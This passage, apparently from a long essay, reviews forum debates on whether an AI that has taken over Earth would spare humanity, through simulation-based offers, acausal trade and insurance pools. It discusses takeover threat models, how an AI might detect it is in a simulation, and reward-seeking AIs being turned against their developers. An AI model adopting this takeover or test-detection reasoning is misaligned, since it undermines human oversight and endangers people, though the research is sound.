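The other side answered that this is true only of a weak AI. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher who broadly agreed with him, argued that the AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent police officers to every living person. Matolcsi accepted that an AI might be violent until it could stop rivals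 from appearing, but couldn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help.

One of Yudkowsky's critics argued instead that an AI might lose little by killing people and still gain too little to make it worthwhile, especially if other AIs then distrusted it. The critic compared this to the United States, which could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would gain even less than it would lose. The reply was that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone while losing almost nothing. Ord's figures support that reply if killing people really saves time, since even a month saved is worth a quarter of a galaxy. The critic would have to show that the AI would lose more than that through resistance or a bad reputation.

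Both sides accept that many people may die during the takeover, even if the AI means to spare the rest. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed, but he concedes that a few planets are negligible compared with a better chance of being the first AI to take over. An AI that wants the whole reachable universe would value a one-in-a-trillion increase in its chance of winning at a billion stars or more. Matolcsi doubts that the AI would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but his scheme wouldn't stop it from attacking the United States with nuclear weapons if that brought it closer to winning.

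Christiano thought conflict was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. If several powerful AIs are fighting, a few days' head start adds almost nothing to their combined gains, but it can give one of them a much larger share. A weaker AI might also carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't interfere. He rated both as more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for their resources. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

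### Whether slight kindness would cover it

If an AI would give up this little by sparing humans, even the tiny preference for keeping people alive that Christiano had in mind would be enough. He pointed out that a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. A slight preference against people would matter just as much. He added that humans would trade much more than a billionth of a universe for their survival.

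Soares replied that his post was meant to explain only why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he added a note saying so. He wasn't confident that people would get nothing. He said they might end up on an asteroid converted into a computer, or in an alien zoo, but he hadn't thought much about which, because he cared more about losing the rest of the universe.

The argument continued under another of his posts. In September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* reprinted much of it and asked for new answers. Christiano argued there that humans, the only intelligent minds we have seen, spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, even though evolution wasn't optimizing for kindness. If an AI's preferences are also a jumble of many parts, he would be surprised if less than a trillionth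 of them were kind.

Soares answered that there are many ways to care about a weak creature's preferences, and most of them would not keep people alive and well. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Given the chance to help some fish, he would rather change them into creatures that understood friendship than give them what they wanted. Christiano replied that most people who try to help someone notice if that person doesn't want to be murdered, and stop. Soares shifted slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He put the support for this at 1 in 1,000 or more.

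Habryka thought that even an AI that began with some kindness would lose it by thinking harder. He compared concern for "existing weak agents" to our ancestors' concern for the gods in the sky, which people dropped when they understood the world better. Greenblatt objected that this seems to imply that humans would also choose human extinction after enough reflection, which he found implausible. Yudkowsky said only that he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

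In some of the new answers, commenters argued that if many AIs compete to build successors, the ones that spend anything on people may lose out to the ones that don't. Another commenter replied that competition puts an AI that cares about long-run power at little disadvantage, because it can compete as hard as the others now and be kind later. But the same commenter saw a problem if the AIs can't coordinate at all. They might heat the oceans to boiling in their race for energy, and people would then need enormous shelters. If only a millionth or a billionth of an AI's concern is for people, it may not be willing to use enough resources to build any. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the AIs agreeing to hold back before saving people takes more resources than they would give.

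ryan b, another commenter, expected kindness to be expensive in computing. An AI that must allow for people in its plans loses mathematical shortcuts at every level, from its hardware design upwards, and the burden is heaviest at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. He also guessed that just working out how much sunlight to spare would cost the AI more than the sunlight is worth. That is hard to believe, since Earth receives thousands of times more power from the Sun than all of humanity uses. The general worry is better. If allowing for people made all of an AI's work even a millionth less efficient, it would lose more than it would by waiting thirty years with aliens nearby. But ryan b gave no estimate of the loss, and an AI that fenced off Earth and planned everything else as if people didn't exist might avoid most of it.

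## Checking whether simulations change the AI's choice

A small offer of resources might be enough to save people, but those likely to make it are in other branches or far across space, and can't give anything to the AI that has taken over Earth. One proposed solution relies on an AI that has just taken over not knowing whether it is in the real world or in a simulation that a much richer civilisation is running to see how it behaves. If that civilisation rewards simulated AIs that spare humans, an AI in the real world has some reason to spare them too.

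Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture." Soares argued against several versions in 2022. Matolcsi thought that Soares had refuted the weak ones but never addressed the strongest, so he wrote that one down, without claiming to have invented it.

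### Matolcsi's proposal

If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the reachable universe, Matolcsi wants it to spend a small share of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. He expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they weren't, the simulators could set aside real planets, let life evolve on them under an artificial sky with fake stars, and watch through tiny robots. In some of these worlds a misaligned AI will take over, and the simulators will then observe what it does.

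To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and must otherwise leave people unharmed. Then it must rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only when they are about to wipe themselves out with a new technology. It has to do the rewriting before it becomes much smarter or better informed, because a mature AI might be able to tell whether it was in a simulation. It may take as long as it needs, since making a lasting change to its own goals means solving an alignment problem.

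If the AI does all this, the simulators check its work, reveal themselves, and give it 10 planets in the real universe to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. If it starts harming people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it, and the most it can then expect is a server to run on.

Suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth. By following the rules, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is a simulation. Matolcsi expects simulated takeovers to outnumber real ones. The AI can still settle the rest of the universe. As its probes spread, it will become increasingly confident that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much space, but by then its code will already commit it to leaving people alone.

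Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade described in a way that is easier to think about. He took the word "bamboozle" from a heading in Soares's post, but says in a footnote that his plan contains no clever trick, because people in lucky worlds give up resources to save people in unlucky ones.

### Whether a young AI could tell

Soares had argued against a plan to train a young paperclipper in games of increasing complexity so that it would never be sure the games were over. He argued that the AI would know when it had reached the real world. Reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could build. It is also the first world the AI would meet that fully explains how the AI came to exist, and the first in which the computer running the AI is continuous with everything around it. The reaction of a global stock market to superintelligent trades may be very hard to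 fake, since doing so might require simulating real human brains. An AI could also factor a suitable large number, which is easy to check and would show that a lot of computing power is available to it.

Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool an AI, but his simulators would own billions of galaxies. They could simulate the brains of stock market traders and factor any number that a young AI on one planet could factor. They could also interfere with the AI's senses. The AI can't know what computers or physics exist outside its world, and it would forfeit the reward anyway by testing whether it was in a simulation.

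Matolcsi also suggests giving the simulated worlds features that would make a real AI doubt its conclusions. Some could contain a humanity even worse at cooperating than ours, so that an AI in our world might suspect that more competent humans were simulating it. Others could have a much smaller universe, so that ten planets from outside would look easy for the simulators to give. The simulators could also tamper with an AI's reasoning to make it think that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment, so that a real AI that reached this conclusion couldn't trust it. Matolcsi isn't sure that this last trick is ethical.

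Matolcsi's ethical principles could let some AIs work out that they are not in a simulation. He wants every being in the simulations to end up glad to have existed, so he would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or to be actors from outside, and he would give the rest a happy afterlife. An AI whose existence was constant misery could reason that nobody with such principles would have simulated it, and conclude that its world was real and that it could kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he thinks the principle matters more, and he considers such an AI unlikely.

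One commenter suggested that an AI could avoid the risk by sparing people for now, building powerful simulations of its own to find out whether the bargain was good, and killing everyone later if it wasn't. The reply was that most of the loss from sparing people comes early, before the AI is really smart. That is true of the delay in leaving Earth. An AI that waited would already have taken most of the loss and would gain little by killing people afterwards, though only the rewritten code would guarantee that it didn't.

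The same reasoning applies to humans, and Matolcsi thinks it should convince us that we are probably in a simulation too. The only relevant thing he knows that an AI can't know is that he is conscious, which is some evidence that he isn't in the kind of simulation he would build. He hasn't found anything that people should do differently as a result, and he finds that slightly suspicious.

### Why anyone would reward sparing people

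Even an AI that thinks it is in a simulation has to guess what the simulators want. Soares asked why they would reward it for being nice to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals skilfully or making corkscrews. He thought people imagined kind simulators out of a wish for things to turn out well.

Matolcsi answers that the AI would consider who has a reason to simulate Earth at this moment. The descendants of people who lived through it are obvious candidates, and he thinks they have at least as much reason as a misaligned AI would. He published the proposal mainly so that a future AI could read it and see that some humans really wanted to carry it out.

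A commenter asked why a paperclipper that had won elsewhere wouldn't run its own simulations and reward AIs that made paperclips. Matolcsi replied that many humans would give up a galaxy in a world they had won to keep Earth in a world they had lost, while a paperclipper has no such attachment to any one planet and wouldn't give up ten planets to gain one. He expected few AIs to compete with humans for Earth, though others could make rival offers.

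Another commenter suggested that, by the same argument, if a simulated AI should be kind to humans, people should stop being cruel to crows, because in some other history the descendants of crows built the AI and now run the simulations. Matolcsi grants that this is a small extra reason to treat animals well. But he thinks the case for sparing humans is much stronger, because some humans alive today fear losing to AI and a few of them might be among the simulators, whereas no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for such a bargain.

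### Why the number of copies cancels out

Soares thinks the number of simulated takeovers is irrelevant, although Matolcsi's description makes it sound important that they outnumber real ones. Soares had already come close to saying so in 2022, when he discussed a plan in which humans would receive half the reachable universe from the AI and use part of it to run simulations where cooperative copies of the AI received 1% of the universe. The AI can keep everything and get 1, or hand over half and get 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. It keeps everything, however many copies the humans planned to run, because they can't run any unless it gives them the resources. This calculation doesn't apply to Matolcsi's version, where what the AI receives comes from worlds in which humans never lost control, and is larger than what they ask it to give up.

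In his first reply to the proposal, Soares assumed for the sake of argument that humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion convincing simulations there. Weighted by measure, there would then be a thousand simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that went by those odds would be almost certain that it was in a simulation. But a paperclipper cares about paperclips wherever they exist, so it compares how many each choice adds across all of reality. The survivors own only a billionth as much as the AIs that won, so Soares concluded that the AI would take the universe in front of it even if the survivors offered everything they had.

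Greenblatt pointed out that Soares had misread the offer, which lets the AI keep the universe it controls except for the resources needed to spare people. Greenblatt supposed two universes of equal measure, one that humans control and one that the AI controls. If the AI kills everyone, it has one universe. If it spares people, it loses at most a hundred-millionth of its universe and receives a millionth of the other, which leaves it with about 1.00000099. Soares added a note to his comment saying that this made the deal worthwhile and that his criticism didn't apply to a request for one planet. He still maintained that running simulations, even many of them, added nothing to the argument.

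For an AI that values planets in proportion to their number, he is right, and the algebra is short. Suppose the survivors' branches have measure w for every 1 of the branches where the AI won. The survivors set aside B planets and divide them equally among N simulated AIs. The odds that the AI is in a simulation are wN to 1, and each simulated AI receives B/N planets. For each planet that the real AI gives up, cooperating brings in wN × B/N = wB planets elsewhere, and N has disappeared. In Soares's example w is a billionth, and if the survivors set aside 10 trillion planets the two extremes look like this:

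| Simulations run | Odds of being in one | Planets paid to each AI | Planets gained per planet given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to a billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Matolcsi agreed that an AI that maximises expected value wouldn't care which of these the survivors chose. Another commenter had called the simulations mostly a distraction from a more ordinary acausal trade between branches.

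If every star has one planet, 10 trillion planets is only about a hundred-millionth of what the survivors could reach. So even with Soares's figure of one surviving branch in a billion, they could easily trade for Earth if the AI lost only the planet itself by sparing it. Soares gave the general condition in a later comment. If humans survive in 1/X of reality and offer 1/Y of their universe, the offer works only if 1/(X × Y) of a universe is worth more than what the AI would lose by sparing people.

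Compensating the AI for a year's delay would be much harder for them. Everything they own is worth 10^-9 of a universe to the AI. With no aliens nearby, the AI would lose 2 × 10^-10 of a universe by waiting a year, so they would have to give up more than a fifth of what they own. With aliens at Matolcsi's minimum distance, the AI would lose 3 × 10^-8, which is more than everything they own. The result therefore depends heavily on how rare the surviving branches are.

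### Counter-simulations

If simulations can make an AI doubt that its world is real, the AI can run simulations of its own. In a comment beginning "Two can play this game", one commenter imagined an AI that wins and then simulates its own early days without rewarding or punishing anything. These simulations would only have to be good enough to reassure its younger self that it was probably not in a simulation run by humans.

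Suppose humans had a small chance p of winning and would run s simulations if they did. If the AI runs n simulations when it wins, which is far more likely, the odds that a young AI is in a human simulation rather than one of the AI's are about ps to n. To lower the chance of a human simulation to p′, the AI needs about sp/p′ simulations. If p is one in a thousand, s is a million and p′ is one in ten thousand, it needs 10 million. An AI that owned galaxies could easily run that many, since the simulations could be short and crude. If sparing people means giving up a share c of the universe, the commenter thought that humans would have to devote something like c/p to simulations and payments to change the AI's choice.

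But counter-simulations that offer no reward run into the same cancellation as before. They change the odds but not the number of planets that the survivors hand over, so they give a paperclipper no more reason to refuse the planets. The required share, c/p, is Soares's condition in another form. If humans win with chance p and offer a share of their universe, that share times p must be greater than c. The commenter suspected as much, and doubted that a simulation arms race would be necessary. A sensible paperclipper would look for the policy that produces the most paperclips. Humans might then get a share of roughly p, as a weak party to a negotiation does, but the commenter saw no reason why that should get them a billion years on Earth rather than a year or an hour.

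Greenblatt replied that p wouldn't need to be large, because a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed. Matolcsi added that an AI trying to defeat the offer would have to give its simulated selves more than the humans did, so it would give up planets to avoid a trade that gained it planets.

### Threats

In 2022, Soares also considered an AI that cares only about its own sensory reward. Humans who survive could run huge numbers of copies of it and give zero reward to those that betray them. He called this a threat in the technical sense, since the humans would be spending resources to harm the AI only to change what it does. An LDT agent ignores threats, because an agent that gives in to them attracts more. He reasoned that if the AI gives in, there will be many copies of it with an average reward of 0.5, whereas if it is known never to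 give in, there will probably be just one copy, with a reward of 1.

The questioner in Soares's post insists that the humans are mad enough to carry out the threat anyway. Soares replies that they would have to examine the AI, see correctly that it doesn't give in, and then punish it regardless. People who say the threat might work have already given up the position that they would carry it out even if it doesn't. If an AI did yield to opponents who seemed unable to back down, other traders would damage their own minds to look like such opponents.

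Matolcsi says he is offering deals, not making threats. This is true for a paperclipper, because the survivors' planets would contain no paperclips if nobody ran the simulations, so the offer can only increase the total number. Even an uncooperative AI gets its server, partly because Matolcsi wants each AI to benefit from being created, so that it has no grounds for treating the offer as a threat.

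He also sketches a more ambitious bargain for AIs that want only to survive, protect a reward signal, or finish some limited task. Such an AI has little use for ten planets or most of the universe. If it builds a successor that is aligned with humans and guaranteed to keep the original AI safe, then hands over power, the simulators promise that the original will survive. If it only leaves people alone on Earth, its chance of survival is 50%. If it harms people unnecessarily, its chance is at most 25%.

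Whether this is a threat depends on what the AI values about its copies. An AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible gains from every simulation, since even a copy with a 25% chance of surviving adds to the expected number of survivors. But simulations hurt an AI that cares about its copies' average chance of survival. Without them, its only copy has just won and will survive. With a thousand simulated copies for each real one, the average chance falls to about 25% if the AI refuses. This AI would be better off if nobody had run the simulations, so Soares's argument about threats applies to it in full.

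### Exploitable AIs

If an AI that wants to survive accepted such an offer, it would receive others like it. Commenters pointed out that anyone with spare computers could simulate the AI and demand a share of its universe, and this competition would keep humans from getting a very good deal. Matolcsi conceded that this part of his plan probably wouldn't work. He had already noticed that the AI might make a better offer than anyone else by first conquering the universe and then giving eternal life to simulated copies of its younger self.

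Another commenter extended the objection to the whole proposal, arguing that an AI persuaded by these arguments would also fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. Other agents would learn to exploit such an AI, so it would never get far enough to take over the world. A defender replied that the basic offer doesn't rely on this weakness, because the AI ends up with more resources on average. That reply depends on the AI having good evidence that someone will provide the resources. If this is merely possible, the offer looks much more like the mugger's.

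Matolcsi would keep the simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason as well as the other debaters assume. Most of them expected an LDT agent that maximises expected value, but he thinks it could easily be closer to a CDT agent. A CDT agent gains nothing from a trade that rests on prediction. But if it may actually be inside a simulation, its choice may physically cause the simulators to give it planets, so running at least one real simulation could matter to it. Running a great many could matter to an AI that ignores small chances, however large the prize. Matolcsi expects the simulations to take few resources compared with the payments, so he would run them in case they help.

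Soares objected that if the scheme needs an AI that is irrational in one particular way, the hard part is producing that irrationality, and he thinks people are about as likely to manage that as to build an aligned AI. A commenter who broadly supported Matolcsi raised a different problem: an AI open to such arguments would plausibly lose everything to others, so humans should bargain with whoever ends up controlling it. Matolcsi replied that the AI would probably think first of simulators descended from humans, and might make its promise to them before it made any worse deals, which would be enough to save people.

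An AI could also err in the other direction. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a tangible planet for simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would struggle to take over the world, but admits that some very shrewd politicians would never accept an argument about simulations. Another commenter expects that simulation arguments that baffle people would not trouble an AI, unless its designers had built in a flaw that others could exploit.

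Researchers have since begun to ask whether AIs like those being trained now would respond to such offers. OpenAI describes a reward-seeker as a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Matolcsi had expected an AI in his scheme to do much the same, treating the simulators' wishes as another prediction problem like those in its training. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which links to Matolcsi's proposal. In May, Redwood published Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which listed this kind of susceptibility among the dangers of AIs that pursue reward, continued deployment and similar ends. Because such AIs often take few resources to satisfy, other misaligned AIs or power-seeking humans could turn them against their developers, perhaps even with "remote incentives" from outside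 the AI project. For the same reason, an AI open to offers from distant simulators who want people spared might also help someone else take over.

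## Judging insurance among civilisations that might fail

Humans in luckier branches can provide enough resources to save those in other branches only if there are enough lucky branches. Greenblatt suggested that aliens could contribute too. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he supposed that naturally evolved life, on any planet, ends up controlling 1% of all measure and spends a millionth of its resources on stopping AIs from killing other species. Together, these assumptions give a fund of one part in 100 million.

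That is fifty times what an AI would lose by waiting a year with no aliens nearby. If there are aliens 100 million light years away on all sides, an AI would lose three times the whole fund by waiting a year, so the fund would cover only about four months of delay. That is still longer than the month Christiano expected.

Soares was willing to suppose that non-human life wins 1% of the time. But he didn't see why aliens would spend a millionth of their wealth on strangers instead of on creatures more like themselves, and he saw no reason for it in functional or updateless decision theory. Greenblatt agreed that the decision-theoretic argument is clearest when a species spends resources to save other versions of itself. But he argued separately for saving strangers, on the grounds that civilisations might all want to insure one another.

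In an insurance pool, the civilisations that keep control of their AIs use some of their resources to save those that don't. Each has a reason to join before it knows which kind it will be. Matolcsi came to like this framing, and wrote that if he were starting again he would emphasise more that his plan was an insurance contract between young civilisations.

### Three planets

Greenblatt's example has three inhabited planets of equal measure in the same universe, so their civilisations can eventually meet and trade directly. The inhabitants badly want not to die, and would give up as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid it. They all agree that each planet has a 50% chance of losing control to its AI, that these risks are independent, and that the other two planets exist. Under the deal, any planet that keeps control gives resources to the AIs that took over the others,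 in exchange for sparing the people there. A planet that would have kept everything for itself gets no help if it loses control.

Without the deal, each planet's people survive with probability 1/2. With it, they die only if all three planets lose, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so they survive with probability 7/8.

A planet that wins has a 1/4 chance of finding that both others lost, in which case it pays for two rescues, and a 1/2 chance of finding that one lost, in which case it splits the bill with the other winner. On average it pays for three quarters of a rescue. If a rescue means compensating an AI for a year's delay, the average payment is a few parts in 100 million of what the winner owns, even with aliens close by. That is far less than the thousandth these planets were willing to pay.

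The insurance helps only because the planets' risks are independent. Suppose instead that a single fact determines the outcome for all of them, such as whether alignment is too hard for any species at that stage of its history. Then all three planets succeed or all three fail, so the insurance never saves any of them. Each survives with probability 1/2, as it would have alone.

### The smoker with a tumour

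Soares accepted that the three planets should make the deal if they had no other options, but he thought trouble would start when the competent ones looked more closely at their own chances. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat, where the smoking is humanity's incompetence and the tumour is the AI it is about to build. People don't form a cancer insurance pool with such a man, though some may give him money as charity. The man can protest that they would all have wanted to join before anyone knew who had a tumour, but the others can answer that they don't smoke.

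Greenblatt replied that the man should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people in which everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old could get excellent health insurance by promising to hand over a millionth of that fortune if they became rich, and the insurers would profit too. Real people do something similar when they buy life insurance young. He attributed the lack of broader schemes to irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

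Greenblatt also changed the three-planets example to answer the objection. In the new version, each planet could think for a while and learn that its risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, but hasn't done so yet. All of them would prefer to sign the insurance agreement before doing that thinking.

He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov set out in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor that is never wrong, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed tails, when it is too late to bind yourself to paying by signing a contract. Before the toss, an agent that always pays expects to gain $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but once the coin has landed tails, it gets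 nothing for its $100.

The winners in an insurance pool face the same choice, because they pay after turning out to be safe, for the sake of the case where they didn't. An agent following UDT pays Omega, because it sticks to the policy that looked best before the coin landed. Greenblatt replaced the coin with the twentieth digit of pi, which Omega hadn't looked up when it offered the game. He thought this was exactly the position of a civilisation that could work out how competent it is, and that UDT was invented for such cases.

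The digit of pi makes the problem harder, though, because it doesn't vary between branches. With a quantum coin, a version of you in other branches really did get $10,000, but with a digit of pi, the people who would have benefited don't exist anywhere. Nesov had raised much the same difficulty in a postscript, supposing that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches. Likewise, if alignment is beyond a species like ours, humanity succeeds in no branch.

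Matolcsi's version of the contract has a similar weakness. He wanted it to cover the size of a civilisation's universe as well as its skill, so that those in large universes would rescue those in small ones in the hope of being rescued from a still larger one. He noticed that if there is a largest universe, its inhabitants may eventually learn that no larger one exists, and would then have only charity as a reason to keep rescuing others. Greenblatt doubted that this part would get us rescued, because he expected saving people in a place with more measure to take more resources.

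### Paying the driver

Soares thought that many people on the forum had misunderstood LDT as a theory about keeping commitments made in ignorance. He explained his own view with a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if he sees that you will pay him when you get there. A follower of CDT would keep the money once he was safe in town, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves him in the desert.

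Greenblatt and Soares agreed that LDT agents pay in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Greenblatt usually explains such cases by asking what you would have committed to beforehand. Soares says he pays without needing an earlier promise, because when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Greenblatt replied that he agreed about the theory and talked of commitments only because readers find them easier to follow.

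Soares's explanation leads him to ask a different question about the pool, however, because the hitchhiker owes his life to a driver who could see what he would do. A civilisation that has won should therefore look for whoever could have seen what it would do and saved it if its history had gone wrong. Soares expects competent civilisations to do this and pay those parties. But humans can't see the aliens and don't know how to make their own actions depend on whether the aliens pay. They can only say that they sincerely intend to pay for strangers if they win, and hope that someone else does the same.

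Not everyone in the thread thought it was right to pay the driver. Anthony DiGiovanni said that at the cash machine he would be better off keeping the money, even though his earlier self is better off if the driver predicts payment. He cares only about the real world, and doesn't see why he should act as though he cared about worlds that don't exist. A pool whose winners reasoned this way would never pay out. Wei Dai found it puzzling that someone who cares only about the real world would ever want to bind his later self, who knows more about which world that is. But Dai also said that he no longer fully endorses UDT, his own theory, under which the winners should pay. He still prefers it to any other specific approach.

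### Other uses for the premium

Even a civilisation that wants insurance may find better options than a pool that includes humans. Soares imagined a competent species that faced a small chance of a few rogues starting an uprising and launching an AI before it was ready. The species knows its rogues well, so it could probably work out exactly what their AI would want and offer it a trade directly. He guessed that there are many such opportunities, and that they would use up the resources set aside for insurance before anyone considered humanity. He also asked why aliens who wanted to save a dead civilisation would trade with its AI when they could run a copy of some dead civilisation themselves.

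This objection is strongest if the budget is fixed. In Greenblatt's example, the planets would give up to a thousandth of their resources to survive, and insuring against a few rogues would take very little of that. A species that had secured all the protection it could get from its close relatives might therefore have plenty left. But it would use the rest to help strangers only if doing so protected it from some remaining risk, and a species already sure of its own competence has no such risk to insure against.

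### A contract that forbids thinking

That is why the pool has to ask its members to set aside what they know about themselves. Soares compared this to an offer that becomes void if you read the small print or think too hard about it, which most people would take as a sign that someone is trying to cheat them. Neither he nor anyone else has a full theory of when an agent should ignore something it could work out. But he suggested that an agent offered payment to make a decision that doesn't depend on some fact should accept if the payment is worth more than knowing the fact.

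Under the rule, you should accept in the case of the digit of pi. Knowing the digit would let you avoid a $100 loss half the time, which is worth $50, while ignoring it gives you a half chance of $10,000, which is worth $5,000. But Omega has to check that you really ignored the digit. If Omega only asked what you would do on being told that the digit had gone against you, you could cheat by working it out yourself. You would refuse to pay if the digit really had gone against you, and otherwise agree, knowing that the case was hypothetical and you would never have to pay.

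Soares thinks competence is different from a digit of pi, because a civilisation uses its competence in all its reasoning. To ignore its ability to think of better policies, it would have to stop thinking of them. He expects a competent civilisation to have already realised, by the time it considers the pool, that it should look for parties who can see what it will do. He concludes that humans who ask it to forget this are trying to wish themselves into a healthier pool.

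A commenter, JamesFaville, answered that this confuses humans alive today with the aligned AI that humanity might build. Today's humans can't make their decisions depend on what aliens do, and can't rescue anyone. The AI is the party to the contract, and its ability to reason has little to do with how competent its makers were. It can think carefully about everything else while ignoring whether its makers were likely to succeed.

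He separated the facts that bear on that question into physical facts about a civilisation's history and logical facts about what kind of AI a civilisation with that history goes on to build. Neither kind is much use without the other. An AI could use everything it knows about human history, up to about the present, and leave out some of the logical facts needed to infer from it what kind of AI humanity would build. Those facts would then play the same role as the digit of pi.

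On this view, other AIs would trade with our possible aligned AI even if it never comes to exist, and would discount its offers by how likely it seemed to exist before anyone worked out whether it would. Greenblatt had understood Soares to think a takeover was about 85% likely, which leaves a 15% chance of an aligned AI. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number would then want more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, planets for each one it gave up. If it counted only the real branches, and hardly any of them contained an aligned AI, there might be no offer large enough.

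JamesFaville thought the proposal could fail in several ways. The AI might have a better offer that required everything it owned, or finding the right partner among all the possible ones might take too much effort. It might also dislike what the humans were asking for so much that nothing offered in return would make up for it. He added that insurance buyers are cautious, and someone who joins a pool to avoid a disaster may not want a partner who, on further thought, turns out never to have existed. The proposal therefore works better if the AI on the other side is willing to gamble for a good average return than if it wants insurance itself.

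### Failing together

Greenblatt's own answer was to limit the pool to civilisations that look about as competent as ours, judged by what Soares knows today, so nobody would have to fool a more competent species. None of these civilisations would know that it was a good risk. Humanity would have a real chance of being among those that pay, and it could leave the details for later, as long as the winners then chose sensibly.

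He granted that failures in the pool would be highly correlated, but thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of members would fail. Even in the worst tenth of cases, where alignment turns out to be very hard, he expected more than 0.1% to keep control. If exactly 0.1% did, each survivor would have 999 others to rescue. Using the earlier figures for a year's delay, that would take about 2 parts in 10 million of its resources with no aliens nearby, and about 3 parts in 100,000 with aliens at Matolcsi's minimum distance. If each survivor gave a thousandth of its resources, they could rescue all the others as long as at least about one member in 33,000 survived with aliens close by, or one in 5 million without them.

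Soares thought there was a decent chance that civilisations' failures at alignment were "hypercorrelated". Much of his expectation of doom came from cases where Earth is nowhere near able to solve alignment but could if it were like dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional world whose people are much better at cooperating and planning than we are. In such cases, he thought, an insurance pool that included aliens who look as doomed as humans would be little better than a pool of all the human histories that have branched off in the last 12,000 years.

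A larger pool can't remove a risk that all its members share. Suppose each member has even odds of survival without the pool, and there is a chance c that one shared fact decides the fate of all of them, but otherwise their risks are independent. Then each member's chance of survival can never exceed 1 − c/2. If c is one in five, a pool of three gives 80%, and a pool of a thousand gives 90%, the maximum. Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how large c is and whether a few members would still survive if the shared fact is a bad one. Greenblatt's 0.1% and Soares's reply are both guesses about these questions.

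Greenblatt could include more competent species in the insurance pool, and they would have more to pay with. He had told Habryka that such aliens might rescue us even if every species like ours fails. Habryka disagreed, though he said he hadn't thought about it very hard. One problem is that the more these species differ from us, the less our willingness to pay is linked to theirs. Matolcsi had argued that humans who decide to pay if they win are partly responsible for their own rescue, because their decision is linked to the decisions of others. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do it too if he were big and strong. Another commenter, Mitchell_Porter, thought the child deserved no credit.

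Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers who split off from us long ago and became far wiser. He rejected it for rescuers who are genetic copies of people alive today, since their decisions should be strongly linked to ours. But these copies are also the people most likely to fail when we do. A good insurance pool needs members that make similar decisions but don't all fail in the same cases, and most of what makes civilisations' decisions similar also makes them likely to fail together.

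In May 2025, a LessWrong post proposed that each planet choose its strategy partly at random, so that some would survive to rescue the rest. People could agree on a date and a source of random numbers. If the number drawn that day fell in the top 5%, everyone would follow the advice of the most pessimistic researchers, those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and argue about it less. Anyone at an AI lab whose work those researchers thought was harmful would quit.

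To see how this could help, suppose there are two strategies, only one of which works, and it is the same one on every planet. Every planet gives the first strategy a 60% chance of being the right one. If they all choose it, there is a 40% chance that nobody survives. If each planet instead has a 5% chance of choosing the second, then among many planets about 95% or 5% will survive, and there will almost certainly be someone left to keep the bargain. The average share of planets that keep control falls only from 60% to 59%. The proposal acknowledged this loss, which matters most to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind the risk of having none.

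A commenter asked whether a whole planet can have a strategy or a decision theory. A similar, older idea appears in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, which recommended random choice when discussing why we see no sign of aliens. A commenter there thought that randomness wasn't enough. Suppose an exam has one question, which is to guess the fruit the examiner has in mind, and a student knows that someone equally clever has already failed. The other student probably said "apple", so this one should avoid "apple" instead of picking any fruit at random. This advice would suit a civilisation that knew others like it had failed. A pool doesn't need that knowledge, since it gains from variety even if nobody knows who has failed so far.

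Random choice helps only if at least one of the available strategies works. If Soares is right that Earth is nowhere near able to solve the problem, civilisations in a pool of similar ones would be choosing at random among plans that all fail.

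## Checking whether payers could find the right AI and outbid others

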